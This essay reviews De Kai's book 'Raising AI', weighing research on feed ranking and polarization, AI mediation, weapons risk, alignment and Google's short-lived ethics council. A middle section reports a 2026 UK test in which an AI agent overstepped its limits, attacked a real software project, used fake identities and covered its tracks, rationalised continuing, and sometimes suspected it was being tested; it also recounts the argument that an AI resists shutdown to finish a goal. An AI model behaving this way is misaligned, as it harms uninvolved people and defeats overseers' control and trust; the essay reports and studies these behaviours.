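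A companion experiment more directly tested the effect of omitting other views. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied another group of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. For some of them, the researchers cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. Those users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but they felt no warmer towards their opponents. The study was precise enough to rule out effects on attitudes larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. This is the strongest evidence against De Kai's account, because the experiment changed what he thinks causes the damage.

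A smaller experiment on X found an effect by changing people's exposure to hostile posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; revised version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American X users who supported either main party. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

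Participants first used an unchanged feed for three days. For the next week, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the recent trend in American politics. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell with fewer hostile posts and rose with more, by about 5 points out of 100, and sadness did the same by about 4, but the researchers found no lasting effect on either in the survey afterwards.

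This supports De Kai's belief that ranking can make people angrier and colder towards opponents. But the added posts agreed with the user's own politics, and they were harmful because of the hostility they expressed, not because they left out context. The researchers also didn't ask about fear, which his account depends on, and a two-degree drop on a feeling thermometer is far milder than dehumanization.

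De Kai's evidence about fear is weak. He writes in the preface that fear is stronger than anger, and anger stronger than hope and love. The endnote for this claim, reproduced in *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, cites a 2007 university news item about whether fear or hope better motivates people to get fit.

The evidence on whether engagement ranking favours hostile posts is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A feed that ranks for engagement could therefore spread hostility simply by showing more politics. However, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranking amplified posts hostile to the other side.

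*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment, a test of X's own algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among users who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions.

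The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the feed. This helps De Kai's argument in one respect, because the Facebook experiments might have missed an effect by removing the ranking from people it had already influenced. But although Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed people's political opinions, they found no effect in either direction on affective polarization, which is how much people on opposing sides dislike each other.

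Seven weeks, or even three months, is short compared with the decade or two De Kai has in mind, and nobody can run an experiment on a whole society that never had ranked feeds. The evidence so far suggests that he should worry more about the hostility feeds show people and less about the views they leave out.

### Unsourced claims in the book

The LessWrong review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* accuses De Kai of spreading neginformation himself. Its main example is his unsourced claim that the heads of big technology companies, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, have "actually begged for regulation". The reviewer counters that Bezos has offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules. Zuckerberg did co-sign a letter about European privacy law, but it asked for simpler rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' data.

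De Kai's claim has more support than the reviewer allows. In March 2019, Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. That September, Bezos told reporters that facial recognition needed regulation and that Amazon was working on proposals. "Begged" is still too strong, especially for Bezos, and De Kai leaves out what both men did later. Both his sentence and the reviewer's reply, which leaves out the 2019 statements, are therefore fair examples of neginformation.

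The complaint about neurodivergent people is more serious. According to the review, De Kai repeatedly compares AI to an "idiot-savant" and writes that most people agree neurodivergent individuals are "sorely lacking common sense and emotional intelligence". The term usually includes dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as well as autism, so no such generalisation could be true of everyone it covers, and it is an odd one to make in a book about understanding people who are different from oneself. Savants are also rare, as Nautilus' *Autistic Prodigies Since Rain Man* points out, so they are a poor model for the whole group.

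De Kai also writes in the published excerpt that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used AI to "swing" American presidential elections and the Brexit vote. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported in 2020 that it had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries.

### Cultural translation

De Kai's remedy is what he calls conscious cognitive empathy, the deliberate effort to see a subject as someone from another group sees it. In the preface, he distinguishes it from sympathy, which means reacting to other people's feelings from one's own point of view, and from reflexes such as wincing when someone falls. Such empathy takes mental effort that people struggling to feed their families can't easily spare. He wants AI to make it easier, the way the maps on his phone make up for his poor sense of direction.

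In what De Kai calls cultural translation, AI would restate one group's view in terms that another group can understand. For example, it might explain to someone in a city that a rural family wants a gun because the nearest police officer is 40 minutes away. The aim is understanding, and the city dweller may still favour stricter gun laws. The notes for a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Stay Human* describe this kind of rapid reframing as one of humanity's best hopes for escaping polarized narratives.

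De Kai writes in the preface that his research programme is moving from language translation to cultural translation, but he describes no system or experiment there. His Speakers Connect biography mentions that he recently founded the Empathetic AI Institute but doesn't describe its work. For now, the evidence on whether his idea would work comes from other people.

Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested a similar idea in *Can AI Debias the News?*, using OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. In the first experiment, the model replaced emotional words with milder ones, and 176 Republicans each read ten headlines, some original and some rewritten. The changes did not affect how much they trusted the headlines or how open they were to considering the writer's perspective.

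In the second experiment, the model could also change the framing to suit a conservative style. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives found these versions more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals didn't react against them.

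That is encouraging, but the new headline also makes a weaker claim. The original accuses Trump of licensing discrimination, while the new one says that unnamed people see it that way. Some of the extra trust may have come from removing what conservatives objected to, and if so, they have learned less about what the writer thinks. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) found a related problem in news articles that AI had edited or written. The models rarely added bias, but in stories about human rights their measured tone could make the voices that mattered less prominent.

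AI models were also bad at predicting how readers would respond to their rewriting. When Feroz and Kunst had six models simulate the readers, the simulated Republicans responded strongly to the milder wording, which had no effect on real Republicans. Three of the models also predicted that liberals would react against the reframed headlines. A company that tested a cultural translator only on simulated people could easily conclude, wrongly, that it worked.

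*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI mediation can bring people closer together. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, members of small groups wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge afterwards. Unlike the MSNBC columnists, participants could object when a draft misrepresented them.

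## What De Kai fears from AI, and his objection to alignment

De Kai worries about polarization largely because frightened people are getting access to better weapons. He opens the preface to *Raising AI* with Franklin Roosevelt's line that the only thing we have to fear is fear itself, though he thinks AI may help to end civilisation.

De Kai fears that people will destroy themselves "before AIs even get a chance to". AI spreads fear through feeds, search and chatbots, and it also makes weapons easier to obtain. He points to fleets of lethal autonomous drones that people in Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar and elsewhere make with 3D printers and ordinary parts, and he expects biological weapons to spread next. He thinks someone will eventually use such weapons out of fear. He told Strike Graph that engineered germs scare him most, because there would be no place on the planet to run.

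### More weapons in more hands

In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, De Kai argues that only states have controlled weapons of mass destruction so far, but AI could put them within reach of every human, including criminals and terrorists. He asks how likely it is that, among so many people, none would press the launch button out of fear.

The chance that somebody uses the weapon depends mostly on how many people have access to it. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody uses it that year is 0.1% if a thousand people have access and 63% if a million do.

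This supports his alarm about weapons, but fear matters less here than in his account. If a calmer culture halved each person's chance of using the weapon, the 63% would fall only to 39%. Limiting access to a thousand people again would cut it to 0.1%, and would work just as well against someone who acted from anger or ideology.

De Kai doubts that anyone can limit access in this way. In 2019 he said in the South China Morning Post's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI* that hoping to control the technology like uranium was "wishful thinking", so the priority was to change human culture. He may be right about drones, which people can build from widely sold parts. His view is less convincing for an engineered disease, the item on his list most likely to threaten everyone, because making one still takes biological materials and laboratory work that governments can monitor.

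He also wants countries to stop treating AI as a contest. In 2025 he told the South China Morning Post that he would rather call it "the AI climate change challenge" than a race between the United States and China, because AI changes the social climate in which all of humanity competes. The comparison works well for shared dangers, since an engineered disease would not stay in the country that released it. It is also discouraging. Cooperation on the climate has been slow because each country gains from its own emissions and shares the damage with everyone else, and AI developers face a similar temptation.

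De Kai told The Innovator that companies should list the possible unintended consequences of their AI products, publish the list beside their privacy policies, and be liable for negligence if they don't.

### Could AIs be the danger themselves?

De Kai's ranking concerns which disaster comes first and leaves open whether AIs could destroy humanity later. In the preface he treats that possibility mainly as a Hollywood plot, citing films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. He was more careful when he told Strike Graph that people do have to contemplate such issues, but that they distract from immediate dangers.

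The LessWrong review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* praised De Kai's rejection of fear. A commenter objected that critics of fear "need to deal with the actual arguments for danger", and the reviewer agreed that the review hadn't done so. The book's preface doesn't address those arguments either.

The best-known of those arguments applies even to an AI that doesn't hate or fear anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being stopped and to gain resources, and a system more capable than people might succeed. Making people less afraid of each other wouldn't reduce this risk.

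De Kai has discussed AIs more powerful than people at least once, when he told Strike Graph about a debate in Puerto Rico. It took place at a meeting convened by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, in what De Kai recalled as the year before COVID. Four speakers considered whether AIs would kill humanity, keep people like pets or zoo animals, absorb them as uploaded minds, or merge with them.

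De Kai argued for merging with AI, mostly because he disliked the alternatives. Nobody wants to die, he hopes for something better than life in a zoo, and uploading seems to him much like copying the behaviour of a person's brain and then killing them. He thinks merging has already begun, since he relies on his phone for directions and phone numbers. He expects smart glasses to come next, and then perhaps neural implants. People who refuse may end up more or less as pets, like communities that keep 19th-century customs.

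The debate left out a fifth possibility, in which people keep AI separate from themselves and under their control. Merging also conflicts with De Kai's other fears. He thinks AIs in phones already manipulate people's unconscious minds for the companies that run them, and an implant would give the same companies much more direct access to those minds.

### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer networks by having them find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, conditions that ordinary users don't get. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's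 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of these were among the 43 runs involving Claude Mythos 5.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

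Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the limits when the instructions were sound.

This was far from a takeover, since the agents didn't try to escape their isolated machine and one careful person was enough to stop the attack. But the incident resembles Russell's coffee robot more than anything in De Kai's preface, because the model attacked strangers without being driven by fear, hatred or a malicious user.

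AISI then tested whether the model had understood what it was doing. In long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, using simulated tools so that it could do no harm, or asked it about the situation.

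After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would do harm.

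When Mythos 5 did call the maintainer simulated, its reasons were poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, although the year was 2026. All the bad reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue its task.

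### What this means for good examples

The training experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Anthropic partly support De Kai's hope that good examples will produce good behaviour. Mythos 5's answers suggest it had learned to recognise harm, but it often failed to act on that knowledge when it had a difficult task to finish.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it complete its tasks, though they had little information about that training. If they are right, good examples have to compete with the rewards for success, and De Kai's advice covers only the examples.

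Newer Claude models did better in a second experiment, which put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Better training may explain the improvement, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. OpenAI's newer models did worse, with the rate rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in most runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

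Children sometimes break rules they can recite, so the incident doesn't refute the comparison with children. But it does make supervision more important than De Kai's emphasis on role models would suggest. AISI responded by restricting internet access and building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### Alignment with whose objectives?

Alignment is the field that tries to prevent such behaviour, and De Kai thinks it avoids the main question. He argued this in a New York Times essay in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. The essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Should A.I. accelerate?*, begins with the debate between people who wanted to speed up AI and people who wanted to slow it down for safety.

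De Kai calls the choice between speeding up and slowing down AI a false one because it ignores which kind of AI is at issue. He would speed up the development of AI translation and of tools that reduce readers' biases, along with research on how AI should act when goals conflict. He would slow the deployment of systems that make society less stable, such as algorithms that show users one conspiracy theory after another.

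This advice is sensible for products but harder to apply to the underlying models, because the same language model can translate a letter and write a convincing scam. De Kai says that polarizing feeds grew out of techniques from his own field, so faster progress on the uses he likes may also bring harmful uses sooner.

De Kai objects to alignment because people don't agree on what they want. OpenAI then had a research programme on getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to "follow human objectives", and he asks which objectives those are. People disagree about individual liberty and the collective good, free speech and safety from harmful speech, and how much inequality to allow. He writes that if OpenAI's few leaders couldn't agree among themselves, AI can hardly align with everyone. He thinks researchers overlook this disagreement because they are used to training a system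 to maximise a single score, called an objective function.

But De Kai discusses only the political problem of deciding what AI should do, and alignment also includes the problem of getting a system to do it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits people have given it. In the July test, nobody disagreed about the objective. AISI wanted the model to find some data in a simulated network, and neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it to attack a stranger's software. Universal agreement about values wouldn't have prevented this failure, and solving the political problem would help little if models didn't reliably follow the solution.

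Researchers had also considered whose values count. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment should aim for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. In October 2023, two months before De Kai's essay, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project reported that they had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues later took another approach with their AI mediator.

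De Kai's objection still applies to the way developers commonly train on people's ratings. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A standard method scores the answers so that 1/(1 + e^−d) = 0.6, where d is A's score minus B's. This makes d about 0.4, so the scores reflect the disagreement. But training the model to get the highest score pushes it towards A for everyone, including the 40% who prefer B.

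The public vote also left De Kai's hardest cases unsettled. One proposed rule put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made it into the final set, because the groups of voters disagreed about them. Leaving both out was reasonable, but the model will still have to answer users' questions where the two conflict. The organisers also decided whom to ask and what counted as broad support, which again raises his question of who should decide.

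### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of outside advisers that included De Kai. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider difficult cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

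The other seven members were the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James. Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, which was awkward because thousands of employees had protested against Google's work on military drones. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and her appointment caused most of the anger.

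Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying that the council wasn't "the right forum" for him. On 1 April, Google employees published a letter calling for James's removal. Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) reported that more than 170 employees had signed. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) put the count at 855 employees and 143 others by 5:30 that afternoon in New York. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reported that the letter had close to 2,500 signatures when Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

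In the preface, De Kai blames fear. Google's employees feared for their values, conservatives for their way of life, and LGBTQ+ people for their safety. He says AI-driven social media amplified these fears. He also blames misinformation. The BBC described the council as an independent oversight board, when its job was only to bring in voices from outside Google's "California culture bubble".

De Kai is right that the council was never meant to have executive control, and Bryson (2019) says the same in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. But the protesters understood this. The extracts from their letter in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* describe James's role as "a key AI advisory position". They argued that AI's harms follow existing patterns of discrimination, that James opposed the rights of trans people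 and immigrants, and that representatives of vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about AI. *Google workers want ultra-conservative off AI council* (2019), an AFP report, quotes their examples, including AI that doesn't recognise trans people and AI that helps to profile immigrants. People can reject these reasons, but De Kai leaves them out and mentions only a tweet by James about restrooms.

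James's account is closer to his. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) blamed a "rage mob" and compared its hostility with what she met in 1961 as one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Virginia. She said the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views.

Floridi objected to James without joining a mob. He called her appointment a "grave error" in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), and he had personally advised Google to remove her, but he stayed on the council to argue for his own views.

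Social media may well have helped the letter spread quickly, though De Kai offers no evidence that ranking algorithms were decisive. Google's employees also had an internal message board and had recently organised protests. The reasons given in the letter explain the opposition to James better than fear alone does.

Neither explains why Google closed the whole council, since the letter called only for James's removal. Google said only that the council couldn't work "in the current environment". Bryson had expected Google to defend its choice or correct it, and was surprised when it did neither. Google had never explained how it picked the members, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, so it had no published reasons to cite in its defence. Others quoted there wanted a council with real authority, including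 the power to reject projects. They saw the lack of oversight, which De Kai cites in the council's defence, as one of its main faults.

At its first meeting, the council was due to spend a full day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Bryson thinks everyone became less safe because that meeting didn't happen, especially the disadvantaged groups the letter was meant to protect. That is a lot to expect of a council that would have met four times a year and whose advice Google could ignore.
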